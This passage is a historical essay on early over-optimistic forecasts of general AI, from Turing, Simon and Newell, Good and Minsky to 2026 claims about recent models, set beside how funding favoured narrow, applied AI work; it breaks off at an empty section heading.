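# Over-optimistic forecasts of general AI, and why funding has favoured narrow applications

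## General AI, narrow AI and who pays for research

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build machines able to do what people need intelligence for, such as proving theorems, understanding speech or planning a journey. Some of its founders expected one machine to do all of this fairly soon. Herbert Simon, a political scientist and economist who helped to write some of the first AI programs, forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 he forecast that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". By the 1980s, customers were buying much more modest AI programs. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) had one called R1, or XCON, which only helped to configure customers' computer orders. By 1986 R1 was saving DEC an estimated $40 million a year, according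 to a textbook that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in a study of past AI forecasts.

The dates that Simon and others named passed without a machine of the kind they had in mind. Over much of the same period, the agencies, firms and investors behind AI research favoured programs with a definite use and an early return. Perhaps impatient funders underfunded the research that would have made the forecasts come true. But nobody can check that explanation without keeping "general", "narrow", "basic" and "applied" distinct, which much writing about AI fails to do.

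### What the terms mean

General AI here means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, at about their level. Other writers call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), human-level AI or strong AI, and their definitions differ. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, sets the standard at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They measure this by giving machines the kinds of test that psychologists give people and converting the results into a score from 0% to 100%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, a foundation that builds puzzle-like tests for AI, defines a general system as one that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A machine that knew a great deal but learned new things slowly might do well on the psychologists' tests and badly by ARC Prize's standard.

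*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues against using people as the yardstick for general AI. It claims that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so a machine that matched it would not be general either. That may well be right about the word "general", but it matters less for judging forecasts, since Simon and his successors predicted machines that could do people's work.

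High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term from surveys of AI researchers, is a stricter standard than general AI. It requires unaided machines to do every task, from mathematics to plumbing and nursing, better and more cheaply than human workers. General AI has no such cost requirement. It could therefore arrive years before HLMI, so survey dates for HLMI do not apply to general AI.

A narrow AI system is built for one task or domain, such as chess, speech recognition or credit scoring. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. Musser's examples are a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word in a text), which were general but barely articulate.

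Chess shows the difference between narrow and general intelligence. A chess program searches through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to, and a good one will beat a local club player every time. If the board gains an extra row, the program cannot play unless a programmer has provided for it. The club player can hear the new rule and be playing within a minute, though badly. She can also teach her nephew the game, notice that he is bored, and do her taxes. These abilities have very little to do with her chess rating, and many capable people play chess badly.

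Early researchers had a reason to think otherwise. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 account by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck of young AI scientists who believed that a few great principles lay beneath all intelligent behaviour. If so, researchers could discover those principles by studying chess as well as anything else, then apply them to other problems. The argument fails if a chess program can win without using such principles. François Chollet, who devised the first of the ARC tests, later made the point more generally. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), he holds that benchmarks measure skill, and that a developer with enough training data can give a system skill without giving it any general ability to reason.

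### What makes a forecast scorable

To judge whether a forecast was right, a reader needs a stated capability, a date, and a test for that capability. Simon's chess forecast had all three, with the world championship as the test.

*Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of a National Research Council history, describes what happened when the US defence research agency DARPA set a target without fully specifying the test. In 1971 DARPA began a five-year programme, at $3 million a year, to build a computer system that could understand continuous speech. Its advisers proposed a target of 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people on a restricted subject, but nobody had worked out the full details of the testing at the outset. Five years later HARPY, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, came close to the target and may have beaten it. Researchers and DARPA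 managers disagreed about how the tests had gone, some of them concluded that the programme had failed, and DARPA ended it without paying for the planned sequel. When the agency resumed large-scale speech research in 1984, its managers and the researchers agreed the evaluation methods with care.

A target of 1,000 words is easier to test than general AI. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that "human-level" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what tools and resources they may use. Current forecasts are often vague in the same way. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond the human level, could be a year to 18 months away. Even after that period ends in April 2028, sceptics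 and believers could both claim to have been right, because "could be" rules nothing out and researchers have not agreed on a threshold for superintelligence.

### Narrow is not the same as applied

Funding agencies divide their budgets into basic research, which people do for the sake of understanding, and applied research, which they do towards a stated use. Those categories concern why somebody paid for the work. "Narrow" and "general" concern how many tasks the resulting system or idea can serve. All four combinations exist:

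| | Basic | Applied |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A proof about one search algorithm | R1, configuring orders for DEC |
| **General** | The General Problem Solver, a 1957 program that imitated how people solve problems | A general-purpose model sold as a product |

A general-purpose model is one large trained model, such as a large language model, that serves many uses. A company that sells access to one is doing applied work, since it has customers and prices, but its product is about as general as AI has so far become. A proof about a search algorithm may have no known use and also have nothing to do with general AI. Here, "general research" means work on abilities meant to carry over to many tasks, without a particular product in view.

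Projects can also move between basic and applied research, or fit neither category neatly. DENDRAL, which researchers at Stanford began in 1965, worked only on the structure of organic molecules. Its builders chose that small domain to study how a machine might reason scientifically, and Stanford later licensed part of the software commercially. Shakey, a robot from the Stanford Research Institute, came out of a plan for machines that could gather information in hostile places. That aim was applied, but to get the robot moving its builders had to do basic research on planning, language and vision. When DARPA launched its Strategic Computing Program in 1983, it budgeted the money as applied although the goals required fundamental advances. A rising applied share in a budget is therefore weak evidence on its own that funders had given up on general AI, and has to be checked against what the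 researchers did with the money.

### Who pays, and what they want to see

The Rockefeller Foundation, a private philanthropy, gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop where AI research began in earnest. Since then, most funding has come from public agencies, companies and venture investors.

A public agency has to persuade the government and legislature that its spending serves its mission. This constrains researchers less when the agency defines that connection loosely. J.C.R. Licklider, who ran the computing office at ARPA (DARPA's earlier name), argued in 1964 that AI was a key to advanced military command systems. This argument was broad enough that, for the first ten to fifteen years, researchers at the main laboratories regarded their work as almost free of immediate applications. From 1969, Congress wanted a much closer link between research and military use.

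Firms need research to bring savings, sales or a position that rivals cannot easily take. IBM sent researchers to the 1956 workshop, but an internal report of about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for AI. Exxon hired the speech researchers James and Janet Baker in 1979 and left the speech business less than three years later. Not all firms are so impatient. The Bakers had left IBM because they thought the company was too slow to sell simpler systems. Nor do firms always choose narrow work. Alphabet, Google's parent, expects to spend around $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, and AGI remains the guiding ambition of its laboratory Google DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*.

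Venture investors buy shares in young companies, largely with other people's money, which they have to return with a profit. They usually do this by selling their shares when the company joins the stock market or a larger firm buys it. A start-up therefore has to show them growth that a later buyer will pay for, within years rather than decades. In the 1980s, venture investors backed makers of expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules taken from specialists in one domain. According to Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, Anthropic, which develops the general-purpose model Claude, joined the stock market in November 2026 and raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. So a company need not build something narrow for its investors to be able to sell their shares, at least in the market of 2026.

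### The field from 1956 to 2026

The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. Programs of the next few years proved theorems and solved puzzles, and from 1962 ARPA paid for large laboratories at MIT, Carnegie and later Stanford. In the 1970s disappointment led to the first of the AI winters, periods in which funding and interest fell. Expert systems drew money back in the early 1980s, but they disappointed many buyers, and a second winter followed. Researchers who relied on statistics made steadier progress, and in 1997 the Bakers' company, Dragon Systems, began selling a program that took dictation in continuous speech. That same year IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, thirty years after Simon's date. From about 2012 neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written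 rules, overtook older methods in one domain after another. Large language models then handled many of those domains in a single system, and OpenAI's ChatGPT brought them to the public in late 2022. OpenAI released a far stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. Two months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with Claude.

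### Whether general AI has arrived

The newest systems are very capable. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions and that people can solve in full. Astra scored 62.7% on it when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when it could use memory features that OpenAI had designed for it. Alpöge's proof settles the Riemann Hypothesis, a question about the prime numbers open since 1859. The proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it within a day.

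People who have looked at such results disagree about whether to call the systems behind them general AI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of general AI after Astra's release, "I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said it had arrived. Neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes, so their claims, like forecasts without a test, cannot be scored. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that general AI arrived years earlier, with the first large language models, because a machine that has mastered language can take on an open-ended set of requests. Google DeepMind itself says only that general AI is close, according to Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026).

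ARC Prize declined to call Astra general AI, although Astra nearly finished its test. The games in the test have fixed rules and definite goals, which ordinary life mostly lacks. The Riemann proof is also less clear-cut evidence than it looks. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports Alpöge's account that he pointed the project towards a promising approach and Claude then made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. That is astonishing, but it is one domain, and a specialist chose the direction.

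Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects that machines still cannot drive wherever a teenager can, or match an eight-year-old at physical tasks. This is strong evidence that machines have not reached HLMI, but weaker evidence that they have not reached general AI in the sense used here, which concerns intellectual work. Joscha Bach, an early adopter of the term AGI, objects that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet first, and this does apply to general AI in that sense. Whether it disqualifies today's models depends on whether general AI is defined by what a system can do or by how it learned to do it.

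Reports on ordinary intellectual work, which would be the most useful evidence, are mixed. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the management scholar Ethan Mollick tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a range of jobs. At its first attempt, the model turned a tiny keyboard into a games console, though he knew of no public instructions for the keyboard. Mollick asked whether the model was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He answered "almost", because it still fell well behind people on important parts of many tasks. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), tests by Hendrycks and colleagues in 2025 found similarly uneven abilities, with wide knowledge but serious gaps in long-term memory. Those tests predate Astra and Fable 5.2, so they cannot settle the question for either model. In *The Most Important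 Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks models complete in real research are much shorter than extrapolations from benchmarks imply, and that the gap is growing. Anthropic has not published similarly detailed figures, so nobody outside the company can say whether the same is true of Claude.

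## What was predicted between 1950 and 2000

People were arguing about whether AI forecasts had come true long before anyone made such claims for GPT-6 Astra. In 1994 Herbert Simon told an interviewer that three of his four predictions of 1957 had come true within the ten years he had allowed, but going by the wording he published at the time, it is hard to say that any of the four did. *AI prediction case study 1* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2013) points out that people tend to remember their past predictions as better than they were, so it advises looking only at what the forecaster wrote at the time. The table below uses the forecasters' own words where possible. For most of the claims made before 1980, those words come from the originals Muehlhauser quotes.

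| Forecaster | Year | Claim | Horizon | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1950 | A computer will fool an average interrogator at least 30% of the time in five minutes' conversation | About 50 years | Missed; language models managed it in the 2020s |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" | 10 years | Missed; took 40 years |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 10 years | Missed |
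| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer will write music that critics accept as having "considerable aesthetic value" | 10 years | Missed as worded; Simon disagreed |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | "most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs", or of statements about programs | 10 years | Missed |
| Good | 1959 | "a really useful artificial brain" | 13 to 30 years | Missed |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" | 20 years | Missed |
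| Minsky | 1961 | Machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" | "Within our lifetime" | Had not happened when he died in 2016; "may" rules nothing out |
| Good | 1962 | Machines that design better machines, leading to an explosion in science | 16 years (1978) | Missed |
| Good | 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine" by 2000 is "more probable than not" | 35 years | Did not happen |
| Minsky | 1967 | The problem of creating AI "will be substantially solved" | "Within a generation" | Missed |
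| Good | 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine "c. 1994 ± 10" | 14 to 34 years | Missed |
| McCarthy | 1977 | "five to 500 years" | 5 to 500 years | Open until 2477 |
| Moravec | 1988 | Computing power equal to the brain's in a $1,000 machine by 2030 | 42 years | Not yet due |
| Vinge | 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years, and a surprise if it comes after 2030 | 30 to 37 years | First date passed; second not yet due |
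| Kurzweil | 1999 | Machines at the human level by 2029 | 30 years | Not yet due |

### Turing and the Dartmouth proposal

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing, a British mathematician and pioneer of computing theory, described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. He thought that in about fifty years a computer would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Armstrong and colleagues shorten this to a forecast that an AI would pass the Turing test by 2000, which makes it sound more demanding than it was. A machine that fools three people in ten for five minutes may still be unable to do any human job. But Turing's forecast was more specific than most later ones, since it gave a date, a threshold and a time limit.

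The organisers of the Dartmouth workshop gave no date for general AI. In their 1955 proposal they asked for ten men for two months, and expected "a significant advance" on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language and to improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues find the plan well thought out but conclude that its predictions were very wrong. That seems harsh, because the proposal predicted only an advance on at least one problem, not a solution to all of them. John McCarthy, one of the organisers, evidently hoped for more than the proposal stated. In 2006 he recalled that the workshop had fallen short of his expectations because AI was "harder than we thought".

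### Simon and Newell's four predictions

Simon gave his talk on 14 November 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared it with Allen Newell, his collaborator at the RAND Corporation, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Operations research, the mathematical study of how to run organisations, could handle well-structured problems, where the goal is a number and a known calculation finds the answer, but most of an executive's decisions are not like that. Simon and Newell's example was drafting a policy on sick leave, where the executive is searching for words rather than a number.

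People solve ill-structured problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing that it will succeed. Simon and Newell had a program that used heuristics to find proofs in logic, and they concluded that computers could now begin on problems previously left to judgement. Conversable Economist, an economics blog, quotes the talk at length, including Simon's warning that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". One of them could tell the letter O from the letter A. Simon nevertheless said that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Unlike the four predictions, this one had no date.

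**Chess.** Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world champion by 1967, unless the rules barred it. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* (Sullivan, 1997) noted that the match was not for an official title, but this hardly matters, since most people regarded Kasparov as the best player alive. *OMNI INTERVIEW* (Stewart, 1994) reports that Simon had already admitted being off "by a factor of four" and had correctly predicted that the job would take 40 years instead of 10.

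Simon's excuse was also that he had expected the excitement of the field to bring a huge increase in work on computer chess, which did not come. If he was right, the forecast failed for lack of effort, which is how people now explain the failure of much larger forecasts. But this explanation does not fit well with how the machine eventually won. Simon told Stewart that the best chess computer of 1994 looked at 50 million positions before each move, whereas a grandmaster seldom considers more than 100 possibilities. Deep Blue also searched huge numbers of positions, using computers vastly more powerful than any that existed in 1967. More chess programmers in the 1960s might have written cleverer programs, but they could not have bought that hardware. According to Gobet, in *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, Simon was pleased that Deep Blue won but disappointed that it won by brute force.

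In 1994 Simon counted his prediction about a mathematical theorem as fulfilled by 1967, but he had changed it. He now described it as a forecast that a computer would prove "a significant mathematical theorem". The published prediction also required the computer to discover the theorem, and the theorem to be new. The nearest match Sullivan could think of came in 1996, almost thirty years late, when a program at Argonne National Laboratory solved the Robbins problem, a question in algebra that had been open for more than 60 years. The proof was impressive, but the program had not discovered the statement it proved, which Herbert Robbins had posed in the 1930s.

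**Music.** Simon's evidence was the *Illiac Suite* and the *Computer Cantata*, which Lejaren Hiller and his collaborators had composed using a computer at the University of Illinois. Simon played recordings to several professional musicians without telling them what they were hearing, and they found the music aesthetically interesting. "I didn't say it had to be great music", he told Stewart, but he had said that critics would find "considerable aesthetic value" in it. The weaker standard he applied in 1994 had also been met before he made the prediction, since he mentioned in the 1957 talk itself that the Illinois computer was composing music and that a competent judge had called the result "aesthetically interesting".

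**Psychology.** Simon allowed that one could quibble over the word "most" in his prediction, but Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* suggests a larger error. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, whose co-founder was sympathetic to the new psychology, was still running no simulations of thought in 1969. Its computer was used for 83 hours in an average week of 1965–66, including 56 hours of debugging and maintenance. Even in Simon's own department, most of the younger psychologists stayed with behaviourism. Psychologists adopted the idea of the mind as a computer in large numbers only after they had personal computers, from the late 1970s. Simon correctly predicted the direction in which psychology would move, but the change took at least a decade longer than he expected.

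In emails with Rapaport about the chess forecast, Simon called his four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, 1998).

### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's 1960 forecast is the most ambitious of the five, and writers who cite it usually leave out the discussion that followed, about which jobs people would still have in twenty years. Simon relied on comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party should do the work at which its lead is largest or its lag smallest. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary may still do better to leave him the typing. In the same way, Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which the machines' lead was smallest. These included some manual work in rough surroundings, operating earth-moving equipment, some problem-solving without a set procedure,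 and services that depend on meeting people face to face.

Muehlhauser infers from this passage that Simon may not have been forecasting anything like HLMI. He is right in the narrow sense that HLMI would leave no job that people do more cheaply. But comparative advantage determines who will do a job, not who could do it. The secretary has a comparative advantage in typing even though the lawyer types better. Simon qualified his claim with the word "technologically", but he still predicted that machines would be able to do any human work by 1980. That was at least a forecast of general AI, and it failed.

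The paper's predictions about how people and machines would divide work have aged better. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, argues that they "hold up remarkably well". Simon seems to have forecast much better when he reasoned about the economics of a new machine than when he guessed its arrival date.

### Good, Minsky and McCarthy

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, published four forecasts, changing his mind over time. In 1959 he estimated that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. This estimate assumed that such a brain would be built within a century, which he thought likely. He predicted that once a machine was good enough to design a better one, an "explosion" would follow and people would no longer need to work.

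In 1962 Good described how he thought a machine with human intelligence might be built. He thought the main difficulty was to build one with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because evolution had taken billions of years to get that far and only a million more to produce people. A machine as intelligent as a baby would then cost many times as much but need no new principle, and one as intelligent as the infant Newton would cost only slightly more than that. Its builders could educate it and ask it to design its successor. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

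By 1965 Good was saying only that an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, was more likely than not before 2000. In 1970 he named 1994, plus or minus ten years. His four targets differ, so the comparison is rough, but in eleven years his central date had moved from 1979 to 1994, and the predicted wait had grown from 20 years to 24. Good did at least state ranges and odds, and he moved his dates when progress was slow, but even his widest range ended in 2004.

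Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth organisers, was vaguer and more confident. In 1961, when he was 33, he wrote that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and that he believed Simon's group agreed. In 1967 he went further, writing that he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline for this forecast passed in the 1990s.

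McCarthy's early views are harder to establish. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded the Stanford AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade, but that is a second-hand account from 25 years later. By 1977 McCarthy was telling a journalist that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs. "What you want is 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", he said, with the Einsteins first, and he believed that it would take "five to 500 years". That range is too wide to be much use as a forecast, but McCarthy clearly thought that money could do little good until the field had the right ideas, which nobody can produce on schedule.

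### The *Life* magazine quotation

The table omits the most extreme forecast of the period because Minsky denied making it. In *Life* magazine of 20 November 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months after it reached genius level its powers would be "incalculable". Darrach wrote that many of the other researchers he asked found this somewhat wishful and asked for 15 years instead.

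Muehlhauser has collected the reasons for doubt. Two historians of AI, Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, report that Minsky protested in writing soon after he saw the article. Minsky called the quotation "made up" in an interview published in 1997. Bertram Raphael, who worked on the robot Shakey and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. He added that Darrach described Shakey hurrying from office to office, although the team had been changing computers and had demonstrated nothing to him.

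In the article, Darrach misspelled Shakey's name throughout, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth. According to Crevier, Shakey could barely navigate a straight corridor.

So the quotation is poor evidence of what Minsky believed, and his own later account is not much better. In the 1997 interview he said that around 1970 he had shared McCarthy's realistic view that an intelligent machine might take from four to four hundred years. But the earliest record of McCarthy saying anything like this dates from 1977, and the earliest record of Minsky endorsing it dates from 1981. In 1967, only three years before the *Life* article, Minsky wrote that he was convinced the problem would be substantially solved within a generation. He may well not have said "three to eight years" in 1970, but it is hard to believe that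 he was allowing for four hundred. His written rebuttal might settle the matter, if a copy turned up.

### What other researchers expected

Simon, Good and Minsky are famous partly because they made bold predictions. Most early AI papers gave no dates, and researchers who expected slow progress had little reason to say so in print. The best evidence of what the less vocal majority expected is a 1972 survey by the British AI researcher Donald Michie, published in 1973. He asked computer scientists in or near the field when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. Of those who answered, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50 years.

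Sources differ on how many people took part. Muehlhauser quotes Michie's description of 67 British and American scientists, while Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 respondents. Perhaps four people skipped this question. The percentages match neither count, because no whole number of people out of 63 rounds to 42%, and none out of 67 rounds to 32%. Either way, the sample is larger than all the other recorded forecasts from before 1980 combined.

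Grace puts the median answer at fifty years, or 2022, a longer wait than in most later surveys of researchers. The form seems to have offered only about five options, so some of those who chose fifty years may have meant 35. Michie also did not record how confident the respondents were. Still, about three quarters of them avoided the mistake their generation is known for, which was to expect human-level machines soon. Those who expected such machines by 1992 were wrong. Those who expected them by 2022 were also wrong, unless one accepts Agüera y Arcas's view that the first large language models already qualified. The largest group was right to expect a longer wait, though the disappointments of the 1960s may already have taught some of its members caution.

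The forecasts also had doubters before those disappointments. Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, answered the 1957 talk in *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (1958) with a sarcastic rule for would-be prophets: "Never make negative predictions." He also thought it irresponsible to talk of machines that think, learn and create without defining the terms. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, Simon and Newell replied that they meant by these words exactly what people mean when they apply them to human beings. On the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, someone who had read about the RAND chess program recalls laughing at Simon's forecast "because I knew too much about chess".

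Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, was more cautious. At a panel discussion in 1961 he granted that a computer could in principle imitate the brain, but only if somebody could describe the brain exactly, and nobody could. He said computers were good at long calculations but bad at pattern recognition, judgement and insight. He suspected that these would need a different type of machine, in which groups of components worked together and no single one had a simple function. He thought such a machine might be "very difficult for humans to invent". Neural networks have since turned out to work rather like this, although they run on ordinary digital computers.

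In 1963 Shannon expected "remarkable advances" in heuristic programming within ten or twenty years, and remarked that technological predictions are more often too cautious than too bold. But he thought machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, was more sceptical still, though he told the same panel that he was no expert on computers. McCarthy replied that Pierce's picture was static and out of date. Minsky then offered some bets. He said that the IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, could read printed letters faster than a person if properly programmed, and that with more memory it might, though he doubted it, match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" He had noticed that the optimists were describing what a machine might do without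 saying when. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a much fuller case against the optimists in 1965.

Some forecasts were more moderate. J.C.R. Licklider, who later ran ARPA's computing office, wrote in 1960 that an Air Force study group expected machines to do little thinking of military significance on their own before 1980. He wrote that this left perhaps fifteen years in which people and computers would work as partners, though the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". Funders in the early 1960s could therefore have found cautious opinions from people at least as eminent as Simon and Minsky.

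### The 1980s boom

Investment in AI grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, but there is little sign that a second round of forecasts of general AI drove this growth. Enthusiasts promised expert systems, and a customer could check their claims within a few months. In Creative Computing (1983), Simon himself recommended a program called Caduceus to physicians with a difficult case, if only to see whether it had "some different ideas" about the diagnosis. By 1988 the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development, and was saving an estimated $10 million a year.

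Some of the publicity resembled that of the 1960s. In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year "Fifth Generation" project to build intelligent computers. In 1982 *Fortune* opened an article by comparing genuine machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution, but most of the article was about how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. Muehlhauser finds the evidence mixed but concludes that the excitement was mainly about narrow systems with commercial uses. He also reports that a search for published forecasts of HLMI, or something close to it, found only three from 1971 to 1992, none of which had much to do with expert systems.

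Senior researchers urged restraint during the boom. Patrick Winston of MIT told *Fortune* that when funding had been hard to get, the field had found itself "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration", and that he feared another disappointment. If he was right, a shortage of money had helped cause the bold forecasts, as well as resulting from their failure. In 1984 Drew McDermott opened a panel discussion by warning of an "AI Winter", a phrase researchers introduced while funding was still plentiful.

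### Forecasts from computer power

The three forecasts found from those two decades, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, used a different kind of argument. The forecaster estimates how much computing the human brain does, plots how fast computers are getting cheaper, and reads off the year in which the lines cross. In 1997 Moravec estimated that human behaviour would require 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second. In *Mind Children* (1988), he had used a lower estimate and expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain by 2030.

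Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, wrote in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated the trend in computing power and concluded that machines would reach human-level intelligence by about 2029.

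Simon and Minsky had argued from what their programs had just learned to do, and assumed that the remaining problems were of the same kind. A forecast based on hardware prices leaves less room for that sort of enthusiasm, because the price trend does not depend on how last year's research went. But the trend can only help predict when the hardware will be affordable, and the forecaster has to assume that somebody will have worked out the programs by then. Shannon had pointed out this problem in 1963, when he wrote that even with ten billion circuit elements, nobody would know how to connect them to simulate a brain.

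It is too early to say whether this method is more accurate than the judgement of people who run laboratories. Forecasters who relied on it mostly looked thirty years or more ahead, while the early AI researchers had looked ten or twenty. Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023 without general agreement that anyone could build a superhuman machine. Kurzweil's date is 2029 and Moravec's is 2030.

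## Why the early forecasts came too early

An account of the forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s has to explain both why general AI took so long and why able people expected it so soon. Researchers may have lacked ideas that general AI requires, or they may have had good ideas but computers far too slow to carry them out. Or they may have had reasons to promise more than they could deliver. A shortage of ideas or computing power can explain the delay, but not why the forecasters overlooked that shortage.

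### Early success on easy cases

*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) made the fullest case at the time that the field was missing ideas it needed. This review for the RAND Corporation found that quick success in game playing, problem solving and translation had led to bold claims but very little further progress. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had beaten a former Connecticut champion, but chess programs had stalled. In October 1960 Newell and Simon's chess program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Herbert Gelernter, who had written a program that proved theorems in school geometry, claimed in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they were still not doing so by 1965.

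Machine translation was the most expensive disappointment. In the ten years after researchers built a mechanical dictionary, five government agencies spent about $16 million on the rest of the problem. According to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the researchers solved many problems in their first year and felt that a working system was close, but they had solved the easy problems first, and the few left were very hard.

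Bar-Hillel used the term "first-step fallacy" for treating success on a simple task as a step on a continuous path to general AI. Dreyfus compared this to claiming that the first man to climb a tree was on his way to the moon. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) lists the fallacy first among four errors that she thinks still make AI researchers overconfident.

Sometimes, though, an early success does lead to further progress. One of Mitchell's examples is the description of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, as a step towards general intelligence. Later models in the same family can do far more of the work that people do, so the description looks more accurate in 2026 than it did when she wrote. But nobody could have worked out from GPT-3 alone how many steps remained, or whether they would get harder.

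Dreyfus thought progress would get harder because people handle information in ways that the programs of the time could not. A chess player notices an undefended rook without checking every piece, because she is dimly aware of the whole board. People also see which features of a problem matter. Newell and Simon's logic program seemed to do this when it planned a proof, but its programmers had already sorted its twelve operations into eight essential ones and four inessential ones. People can also leave a meaning vague until they need it to be precise. A chess program that had to define "danger" exactly would have to consider more and more of the position, including which other pieces were in danger, so the definition would become circular.

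Dreyfus concluded that digital computers would do well at rote tasks and simple formal ones such as logic, make a little progress on complex formal ones such as chess, and fail at everyday language. AI researchers mostly ignored or misrepresented him. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, made fun of Dreyfus's argument that a computer could not move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong.

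Dreyfus was partly right. Computers beat the best human players at chess by searching through huge numbers of moves, which he had thought could not work without a human sense of where to look. They also came to translate well, and Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, finds neural networks ahead of people in all of the four areas Dreyfus reviewed except problem solving. But the successful translation systems learned from examples, and nobody succeeded with the approach Dreyfus attacked, which was to write down rules for resolving ambiguity.

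Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus's critique was largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He takes Dreyfus's "digital computer" to mean one programmed in the style of the 1960s. This reading is generous, because Dreyfus wrote in a footnote that machines able to do the everyday tasks "could not be digital computers". Dreyfus had found a real gap in the research, but he also blamed the hardware for it.

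### Chess and the combinatorial explosion

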